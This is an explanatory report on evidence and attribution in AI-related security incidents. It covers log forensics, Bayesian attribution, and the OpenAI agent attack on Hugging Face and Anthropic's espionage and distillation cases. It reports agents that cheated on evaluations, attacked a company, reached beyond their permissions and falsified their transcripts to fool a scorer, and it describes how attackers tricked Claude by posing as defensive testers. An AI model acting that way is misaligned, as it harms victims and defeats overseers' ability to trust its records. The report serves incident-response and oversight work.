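Other people also need to trust the copy. Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and when, kept to show that nobody altered it. Suppose an investigator copies a server's disk at 10:15. She computes the copy's hash and records it with the time, the machine and her name. She stores that copy and works on a duplicate. Anyone who takes the stored copy signs for it. If a lawyer or an outside expert computes the hash a year later and gets the same result, the copy has not changed since 10:15.

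The hash cannot show whether anyone changed the log before 10:15. If an intruder edited the server's log at 9:00, the investigator has made an exact copy of a false log, and nothing in the paperwork will reveal the edit. The log is therefore worth comparing with records from a machine the intruder did not control.

Custody is harder to arrange when the source is unknown, because the person best placed to collect the evidence may be a suspect. A storage administrator knows where the logs are, but may also be one of the few people who could have copied the weights. The developer can ask somebody who never had access to the leaked material to copy the evidence, or have two people do it together. It should also keep the list of hashes where the people holding the evidence cannot change it. Outside specialists help with this. Hugging Face worked with forensic specialists, and OpenAI worked with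 advisers including the security company CrowdStrike.

The evidence may include a model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It moved the saved versions of that family of models into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Destroying them would have more reliably stopped anyone from running them again, but investigators would have lost the ability to test how the model behaved.

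### When a missing entry is evidence

Investigators often search a log and find no record of the event they are looking for. The more likely the log was to record the event if it had happened, the stronger the evidence that it didn't.

Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that somebody downloaded a file, and the log shows no download. If the log records 99% of downloads, the chance falls to about 1%. If it records 40%, the chance falls only to 37.5%. If logging was off for that server, the chance stays at 50%, because the search could not have found anything. In general, if the chance was p before the search and the log records a share c of downloads, the chance after an empty search is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc), assuming the investigators search the log properly.

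Investigators need to know how completely a log covers the suspected route and period. A log may record every download through a company's website but miss anybody who copies the disk directly. Investigators can test this by copying a harmless file by the suspected route and checking whether an entry appears. The test will not reveal whether an intruder deleted entries, so a log that the intruder could edit is weaker evidence than a copy on a separate system. If a server normally writes an entry every minute and has none between 2:10 and 2:50, something probably interrupted the logging, but the gap alone does not show whether the cause was a fault or an intruder.

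Hugging Face said in its announcement that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The value of that claim depends on whether tampering would have left a trace where the company looked. Hugging Face also said it had verified that its software supply chain, meaning its published packages and container images, was clean. If it did this by comparing the software with trusted copies, the check would have caught a change that no log recorded. An outside reader cannot judge how thorough either check was, but the company claimed to have ruled out tampering only for the software.

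On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated research project used exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, though that does not prove the two were separate.

Log entries can also be missing because they have expired. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, gives examples of long delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, a victim that kept its logs for 60 days and first heard of the intrusion when the developer did would have had no record of the day it happened. The article's recommendation to keep logs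 for longer is sensible, though a security vendor has an interest in making it.

### What the agents' transcripts added

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out that some was missing.

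About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. One agent became an important coordinator, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the reviewers picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Hugging Face could see that a swarm was acting but could not tell from its logs how the members had divided the work.

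The transcripts also changed the account of the motive. On 21 July OpenAI had said the models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so stolen solutions would have been of limited use to them. The reviewers understood that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Hugging Face could hardly have learned any of this from its own logs.

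The agents' mistaken belief also damaged the evidence. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In roughly 7% of them (about 90 out of 1,300), the agents made some entries show a different command from the one that ran. The reviewers found only small alterations, but even a perfect chain of custody would not have exposed them, because the entries were false from the start. TechRadar's article advises victims to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, and to rely on logs from the system the agent acted on. In this case, investigators could check a suspicious transcript against Hugging Face's record of the commands it received.

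The reviewers also acknowledged that their data did not include all of the agents' activity, so an agent's absence from it does not prove that the agent stayed out of the attack. They had to reconstruct the times of the messages, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". The reviewers themselves misread "PHASEONE" in the messages as a project stage until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They never found out why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

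OpenAI chose the period that the reviewers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June but nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the company's later discovery that agents had compromised its infrastructure, and the reviewers did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, but the reviewers said that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

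The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for AI models. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a concern that other developers might stop inviting outside investigators. Their review is therefore much better evidence of how the agents coordinated than of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

METR has since called for investigations with a wider scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants them to answer, such as which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

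### Federal guidance on evidence

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order requires US agencies to use that term for AI in official communications.

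According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it used and what reasoning it wrote. They should also preserve sandbox and network logs, and the actions and tool calls that their systems rejected. A log of only successful connections, for example, would not show that an agent had tried and failed ten times to reach a forbidden server.

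The agencies also want developers to preserve model weights, intermediate versions from training, and the environments in which the agents ran, to the extent that an investigation needs them, according to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Investigators can then run the same task again and replay the incident against strengthened controls to see whether those would have caught it.

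To keep the evidence reliable, agents should have no access to the processes that monitor them or to the logs. This would make it harder for them to falsify records, as OpenAI's agents did. People should verify the key facts, and investigators should cross-check them with models from outside the family of the model under investigation. The agencies are presumably concerned that a closely related model could share its flaws. Developers should also give timelines and transcripts to the responders at affected organisations. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which may have a complete log of its own systems but no record of the attacker's.

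The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's controls. The agencies do not count cases where an outsider hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, because they treat the agent's action as instructed. A developer whose weights are missing may not know whether an agent took them, or whether someone told it to. The developer therefore has to preserve the evidence before it can tell whether the guidance applies.

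### Gaps in forensics and vendors' records

More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, and the agency set out its findings in *NIST Internal Report 8621*. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. They proposed recording activity at the level of the model's reasoning as well.

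Reproducing an incident is also difficult because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. Preserving the system's weights only partly solves this problem. If investigators run an agent on the same task 100 times and it copies a forbidden file in 30 of the runs, they have learned that it tends to do so, but not whether it did so on the day of the leak.

Many of the necessary records belong to other organisations. Model providers, cloud companies, resellers and other vendors may each hold part of the technical evidence, and an organisation that buys through a reseller may have no direct way to ask for it. Workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. Such contracts would help a developer that suspects a supplier. They would have covered the records that identified the attacker at Hugging Face only if the two companies'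 customer agreement had included terms for an attack by the customer's agents.

Keeping more records also creates risks. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A developer's complete archive of its agents' transcripts could also be stolen. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident. NIST plans to examine logging and forensic evidence further and may update its guidance on managing logs, but it has set no deadlines.

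### Proposals for attributing agents' actions

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants lawmakers to go beyond voluntary guidance. Its September 2026 paper, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that reporting regimes specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of agents' actions. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI argues that the limited, voluntary investigations of recent incidents left important questions unanswered. It also notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

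Attribution can fail even inside one company. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credentials for its shared server, so a log entry under those credentials could not by itself show which agent was responsible. TechRadar's article recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, and Amazon Web Services wants every agent identity to have a named human owner. Both measures would make logs easier to interpret. But OpenAI's agents also passed credentials to one another, and a log would then identify the owner of the credentials but not the agent that used them. Investigators would still need to compare the log with the transcripts.

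Tracing an agent back to the company running it is harder for a victim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent some of their traffic through other people's accounts and services, so a network address could easily have led to the wrong organisation. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' outgoing requests, but an agent that had escaped its limits might be able to send requests without one. Even an identifier that no agent could remove would show only which developer's agent had acted, not whether anybody had instructed it.

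## Working out who was responsible, and how sure one must be

An access log may identify an account, but not the person who used it or whoever that person was working for. Finding the sponsor usually takes evidence from outside the computer system, which few companies can get.

### From an account to a sponsor

The evidence that identifies a machine or account is mostly technical. It includes log entries, hashes of the programs an intruder used, and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices and networks on the internet. To link an account to a person, investigators need evidence such as a payment in the person's name, a door-entry record, or an email address that the person also uses elsewhere. Evidence about a sponsor can include instructions, payments, and signs of who used the stolen material.

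In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divided attribution into technical questions about how an intrusion happened, operational questions about its overall design and the attacker's profile, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. They argued that uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from the technical questions to the strategic ones. Investigators can learn how an intruder got in from traces on a computer, but to explain a motive they have to form hypotheses and judge between them.

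One of Rid and Buchanan's examples covers all three levels. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was studying a series of coordinated break-ins by somebody who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found an online photo album with a folder called "office", and details in the pictures led him to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing because several kinds of evidence agreed. Each link could have been wrong, though, since people register accounts in false names and post photographs of places where they do not work. Staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about research into individuals.

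Investigators with more kinds of sources can usually get further in identifying who was responsible. In 1998, American officials discovered that spies had been taking data from the Department of Defense, NASA and several universities. The intrusions, known as Moonlight Maze, at first overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department joined the investigation in 1999 and added intercepted communications, human sources, and aerial or satellite pictures of suspected buildings. Analysts checked the pictures for newly installed communications equipment. Investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

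A company cannot normally intercept phone calls or order satellite pictures. Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. That still seems true of identifying an operation's sponsor. But an AI developer whose own service is involved has customer records and query logs, so it may be better than most companies at identifying the account responsible, and sometimes the person.

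### How clues mislead

Stolen credentials can make a victim look like the culprit. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes extortionists who stole several companies' API keys, the codes that give software access to an AI service. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's logs would have recorded the thieves' requests under the key of the company they stole it from.

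An account may also have many users. Anthropic investigated one that had helped to write a grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who assumed that one person had written all of them would have built a misleading profile of the suspect.

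Shared tools cause a similar problem. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important pieces of code that were not widely available. The same argument fails for a program anyone can download. Even rare code may point only to a supplier. FireEye found what it called digital quartermasters, which provided the same software to several affiliated groups.

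In a false flag, an attacker plants clues that implicate somebody else. Working hours are easy to fake. When US prosecutors charged five PLA officers in 2014, they pointed out that the officers' systems stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai. An intruder in another country could copy that timetable. Language is just as easy to fake. Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the spying program Careto and signs that its developers had worked on computers set to Spanish, but a careful impostor could have arranged both. Rid and Buchanan still recommended checking for such clues. Planting one word takes almost no effort, but keeping up a false working day for a year is tedious, so a long, consistent pattern deserves more weight than a single clue.

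Mistakes are often better evidence because the attacker had good reason to avoid them. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on the service that hid his IP address before joining a chat system the FBI was watching. The operator of the drug market Silk Road advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing an email address with his real name.

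The skill shown in an attack now reveals less about who carried it out. In 2014, Rid and Buchanan argued that very few governments could have built Stuxnet, partly because testing it would have required centrifuges. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, because individuals using AI were running campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. The older argument still works when an attack requires something AI cannot supply, such as rare equipment or secret knowledge. For example, a thief who went straight to an obscurely named folder holding the weights is more likely to be an insider, but could also be a former employee who remembered the folder or an intruder who read about it in an internal document.

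### Comparing explanations

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. Investigators list every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then assess how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well, such as a post from a throwaway account, does not help them choose. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. They also check whether their conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong.

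Probabilities make the comparison more explicit. Suppose that a developer has lost a file and is considering three sources. Before looking at the logs, investigators assign prior probabilities, or priors, of 0.3 to an insider, 0.5 to an outsider with stolen credentials and 0.2 to a supplier. They then find in the logs that somebody downloaded the file to a staff device at night. They estimate how likely this evidence would be if each source were responsible: 0.4 for an insider, 0.1 for an outsider and 0.05 for a supplier. These likelihoods do not have to add up to 1, because each assumes that a different source was responsible.

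To update the priors, the investigators multiply each one by its likelihood and divide the result by the sum of the three products, which is 0.18. The numbers here are invented, and the percentages do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Source | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Updated probability | If the outsider's likelihood is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 67% | 52% |
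| Outsider with stolen credentials | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 28% | 43% |
| Supplier | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6% | 4% |

One log entry raises the probability that an insider was responsible from 30% to 67%. The last column shows how easily that figure can change. If the investigators learn that thieves often take over staff laptops and work at night, they might double the outsider's likelihood from 0.1 to 0.2, and the insider's probability would fall to 52%. At 0.24, the insider and the outsider would be equally probable. Few investigators could say confidently whether the right likelihood is 0.1 or 0.24.

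Neither 67% nor 52% is the probability that a particular person was responsible. If twelve engineers could log in to the device and nothing distinguishes them, dividing the 67% equally gives less than 6% each. The probability might be higher for the device's usual owner, but the investigators would need more evidence to say how much higher.

The calculation also covers only the sources on the list. Suppose the investigators realise that an AI agent was running on the device. They give it a prior of 0.1, scale down the other three priors to make room, and assume a likelihood of 0.4 that an agent would have left this evidence. The insider's probability drops from 67% to 53%, and the agent's is 20%. Counting the same evidence twice can also distort the result. For example, the log may show that the download used the owner's account, but anyone on that device would probably have been logged in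 to that account already, so this adds little to the evidence that the device was used.

Prejudice can distort investigators' priors. Rid and Buchanan imagined Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists attacked the state oil company and too readily assume that Iran directed them. An AI developer might similarly assign too high a prior probability to the guilt of an employee who has publicly criticised its safety practices. If the answer matters enough, the developer can ask a second team to repeat the analysis from the beginning.

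### Probability and confidence

Two developers could both conclude that there is a 70% chance that an insider was responsible, one from complete logs and the other from an anonymous tip. The first developer has much better reason to trust its estimate. Intelligence analysts use the word "confidence" for how well supported an estimate is, as distinct from the probability itself.

US intelligence agencies were slow to separate the two clearly. According to the National Intelligence University, in the early 2000s they increasingly stated confidence levels without defining them, including in the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, before the invasion. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty.

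The rules that now apply are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts seven terms for probability, each with a range:

- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
- very likely: 80–95%
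- almost certain: 95–99%

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which can depend on the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument, and how well they understand the subject. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. In the lost-file example, an analyst could write, "An insider was likely responsible. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we had little basis for estimating the likelihoods." Low confidence is reasonable here because doubling one likelihood would change "likely" to "roughly even chance".

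ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and identify what new information would change their minds. When they publish again on the same subject, they must explain how the new judgement compares with the old one. But ICD 203 does not define "high confidence", and it applies only to US intelligence agencies. A company that uses the phrase may mean something different by it.

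### Naming a group without identifying it

Security companies often need to discuss an attacker long before they know who it is, so they give a provisional name to a cluster of activity that seems to belong together. Mandiant uses UNC, for "uncategorised", followed by a number. Microsoft uses Storm and a number until it is confident about a group's origin or identity. Either company can later add evidence to the cluster, merge it with another, or give it a permanent name.

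A neutral name lets investigators say that the same group probably carried out two attacks without saying which country or person was behind them. Other names indicate a country. CrowdStrike, for example, uses "Panda" for groups that it links to China, and it called the group in Hartley's investigation Putter Panda. Companies also define groups differently, so one company's group may be part of a larger group tracked by another.

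Anthropic labels each group it finds abusing AI a Generative Threat Group, or GTG, and gives it a number. In the entry on GTG-20006 in its September 2026 report, the company was specific about one operator but cautious about linking him to a state. It described him as a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz", without giving his real name, and judged his methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It also considered its attribution consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

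Publishing what is known about an unidentified group can be useful even without accusing anyone. In 2013, Kaspersky reported on two spying operations, Miniduke and Icefog, without naming a suspect or even a suspected country. Rid and Buchanan noted that both operations disappeared after the publicity. A developer that publishes the addresses and methods used in a theft could likewise help other companies find the same intruder before anyone knows who it is.

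### Legal standards of proof

Courts and police work with standards of proof, which set how sure a decision-maker must be before acting. The main ones in US law are:

| Standard | What it requires | Decisions that usually call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, beyond a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | Facts that give a reasonable person grounds to believe that somebody committed a crime, or that a search will find evidence of one | An arrest, a search warrant or an indictment |
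| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits, including those over stolen trade secrets or a broken confidentiality agreement |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Some civil claims, such as fraud in many states |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The evidence leaves no reasonable doubt of guilt | A criminal conviction |

Other countries have similar standards under different names. English courts, for instance, decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, which is the same test as preponderance of the evidence. It is the only one of these standards that translates easily into a number, anything above 50%. Courts generally avoid putting a percentage on reasonable doubt.

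A developer that sues an engineer has to prove that this particular engineer took the file. An estimate of 67% that an insider took it does not meet the civil standard for that claim, because the 67% covers every insider together. Courts are also reluctant to find against someone only because they belong to a group that is often responsible. The developer would need evidence about the engineer, such as a copy of the file on their personal drive.

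A developer that has traced a leak only to an account may still be able to sue. US courts allow lawsuits against an unnamed "John Doe", and the developer can then ask the judge to order an internet company to reveal who holds the account. Judges often want some evidence for the claim first, especially if the account holder was speaking anonymously, but the developer does not have to win its case before it learns the name.

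The rules are looser outside court. In much of the United States, a private employer can dismiss somebody without proving misconduct to any legal standard. A British employer generally has to believe honestly, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, that the employee committed the misconduct. No law sets a standard for an AI developer that wants to close an account, and how certain it needs to be depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. A public accusation can lead to a defamation claim, so a developer that names somebody should be prepared to defend its evidence in court.

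An indictment is weaker evidence of guilt than it may appear. The 2014 charges against the five PLA officers described the victims and the stolen data in unusual detail, but Rid and Buchanan observed that prosecutors revealed little of the evidence tying the officers to the intrusions. Prosecutors needed only probable cause to charge the men, but would have needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict them at trial.

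### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic made one of the best-known public attributions by an AI developer on 13 November 2025. In mid-September, it had detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations, though the group had not stolen anything from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them, and it banned the group's accounts over ten days as it found them.

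In its full report, Anthropic stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, was responsible. In a shorter post with the same title, it wrote that it had made this assessment "with high confidence". It gave no probability in either, so readers could not tell whether it thought the chance of being wrong was one in ten or one in a hundred.

Anthropic described in detail how the attackers worked. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were carrying out defensive tests, and they split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for decisions such as whether to use a stolen password or which data to take. The attackers had Claude sort stolen data by its value as intelligence. They also appear to have passed their access on to other teams once they had what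 they wanted.

These details suggest an organised group that was interested in espionage. They fit a Chinese state agency, but they also fit another country's agency or a private company that sells stolen secrets to governments. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so the software did little to narrow the list of suspects. The scale of the campaign does not show that a state was behind it either, because Anthropic itself argued that less experienced and less well-resourced groups might now be able to mount attacks this large. The published account included nothing about the language of the prompts or the attackers' working hours, payments or IP addresses, any of which might have pointed to a country.

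Anthropic presumably had at least some of that information, since the attackers were using its service, but outside experts could not check it. The trade publication SC Media pointed out that the company had not explained how it reached its conclusion or what indicators it had used, and that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly supported the conclusion. It added that this did not make the attribution wrong. According to The Express Tribune, several analysts complained that Anthropic had not released indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let security companies look for the same attackers in their own data. The newspaper cited The Guardian's report that the embassy in Washington had declined to comment.

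Anthropic may have had good reason to hold back, because explaining exactly how it recognised the attackers could have helped them avoid the same mistakes next time. Rid and Buchanan accept that publishing evidence can expose sources and methods, but argue that officials often keep too much secret. Details make an accusation more credible, allow other researchers to test and improve it, and help other potential victims defend themselves. The investigation of Stuxnet improved this way, as several companies and research institutes worked on different parts of its code.

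Later descriptions of the same campaign have been more cautious. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, refers to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". "Likely" would mean 55 to 80% in ODNI's vocabulary, though MITRE may not use the word so precisely, and "nexus" doesn't specify how close the connection to the Chinese state was. In September 2026, Anthropic also described the campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". That may just be loose wording, but an intelligence agency following ICD 203 would have had to explain the change.

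The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction did not affect the attribution, but it made the published evidence of the AI's speed much less dramatic. Anthropic has released more technical evidence in some later cases, such as the web domains behind a network of fake dating apps.

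### The companies accused of distillation

Anthropic revealed more of its reasoning on 23 February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

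Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a specific laboratory "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, details of the infrastructure the accounts used, and request metadata, which is the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic did not publish the addresses or the metadata, but explained how it had reached each conclusion.

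In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic reported accounts with identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. These suggest that one organisation ran the accounts, but they don't show which one. Some prompts were requests for safe ways to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or Chinese party leaders. Almost any AI company in China would find such answers useful, so these prompts hardly distinguish DeepSeek from its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's most specific claim was that it had used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. If true, this is much stronger evidence than everything else Anthropic described about the company, but readers could not judge it because Anthropic did not say what the metadata contained.

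The case against Moonshot also rested on metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It seems unlikely that somebody used those people's details to frame Moonshot, because the operation was apparently meant to collect training data without attracting attention. The seniority of the staff also makes it harder to dismiss the campaign as a junior employee's private project.

Anthropic's evidence about MiniMax was different because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It could compare the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. Any distiller would want the newest model, so the switch is better evidence of distillation than of MiniMax's involvement. The match with the product plans is stronger evidence of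 who was responsible, though competitors often work on similar products at the same time.

IP addresses were probably the weakest evidence in all three cases. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An address in such a network identifies the reseller, and two laboratories could have bought access from the same reseller.

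Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. The accused companies compete with it, and in the same post it used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Under ODNI's standards, intelligence analysts must not shape their assessments to promote a policy. A company is free to do so, but readers then have more reason to want the underlying evidence. Whether the accused companies did anything unusual is a separate question. Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic acknowledged that AI developers routinely distil their own models. It objected that the three companies had used fraudulent accounts and broken its terms of service.

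Later accusations give some support to Anthropic's. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a campaign against OpenAI's models, and the US agencies' advisory of September 2026 named all three companies. The agencies may have had their own intelligence. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories and the authorities, so some of these accusations may rest on the same evidence. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories again two days after the advisory, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek were among them.

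In February, Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the laboratories but did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered them. It warned that foreign laboratories could give military and intelligence services what they had copied, but that is a prediction about how they might use the results. Evidence that a researcher at a company sent the requests can support an accusation against the company, particularly when the requests match its product plans. To attribute the campaigns to a government, Anthropic would have needed evidence of orders or payments, which its own logs were unlikely to contain.

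## Investigating staff when the leaker is unknown

When the evidence suggests that a leak came from inside a company but does not point to one person, the company may investigate its own staff. Nearly everyone it questions will be innocent, and the law may protect the leaker. Before anyone has a main suspect in mind, the company should therefore decide who will run the inquiry, what they may search and how much evidence they need.

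### Access, independence and interviews

Investigators start with the company's list of people who could open the leaked file. They usually have to add names, because people also print documents, show them in meetings and talk about them at home.

The head of the inquiry should not be on that list or report to anyone who is. Any executive the leaked document criticises should also stay out of the inquiry, because he has a personal reason to want the author's name. A company can hire an outside law firm and have it report to a board committee. The firm still depends on the company for its fees, but it has less to lose than the security department by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

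In the US, a lawyer who interviews staff for a company normally begins with an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. She explains that she represents the company, not the employee, and that the company may share what the employee tells her, even with the police. Investigators ask everybody the same core questions so they can compare the answers, and they may withhold a detail that only the leaker would know. A refusal to answer is hard to interpret, because the employee may be the leaker or may not want to reveal that they reported something to a regulator.

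### Legal limits on searches

A company can usually search the laptops, email accounts and chat systems it provides, particularly if it has told staff that it may. In Europe the search must also be proportionate. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the engineer's privacy, partly because they had not checked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

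A private employer cannot seize an employee's personal phone, but it can ask to see it, and an employee who fears dismissal may not feel free to refuse. California generally bars employers from asking staff to reveal personal social media, which the state defines broadly enough to include emails and text messages. It makes an exception for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Evidence that one engineer sent the leaked file to a private account would be a good basis for asking to see that account, but the ability to open the file would be a poor basis for asking 400 people to show their phones.

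US federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors. One exception covers the investigation of an economic loss, such as a theft, but the employer needs a reasonable suspicion, based on more than access to the stolen property, that the particular employee was involved.

### What a match is worth

Suppose that 400 people had access to a leaked document and one of them leaked it. Investigators test all 400, perhaps with a program that searches staff messages for phrases from the published article. The test always flags the leaker, but it also flags 1% of innocent people. It would therefore flag about five people, the leaker and about four of the 399 others, so each person flagged would have only about a 20% chance of being the leaker.

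If there is a 30% chance that the leaker was not among the 400, the average number of correct matches falls from 1 to 0.7, while the number of wrong matches stays at about four. The chance that any given match is the leaker is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 4), or about 15%.

If the leaker was certainly one of the 400, a lone match would have to be the leaker, because the test never misses. But if there is a 30% chance that the leaker is an outsider, the probability that a lone match is the leaker is only about 37%. When the leaker is inside, the test produces a lone match only if it clears all 399 innocent people, which happens about 2% of the time. When the leaker is outside, it wrongly flags exactly one of the 400 about 7% of the time. A lone match therefore raises the probability of an outsider from 30% to about 63%.

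A second test with the same error rates would raise the original 20% to about 96% for anyone who failed both, provided the two tests' errors were unrelated. That assumption is often wrong. An employee who works with outside auditors is more likely than her colleagues to have written about the leaked subject and to have an outsider's number in her phone, so tests for these two things would tend to flag the same innocent people.

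A 15% or 20% chance that an employee is the leaker is a sensible reason to interview them early or examine their company laptop, but a very poor reason to dismiss them.

OpenAI reportedly has a tool that could produce matches of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relies on an anonymous source quoted by The Information, the security team gives the tool the text of a news article. The tool can access internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, and it looks for files and channels containing the published information and lists the people who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

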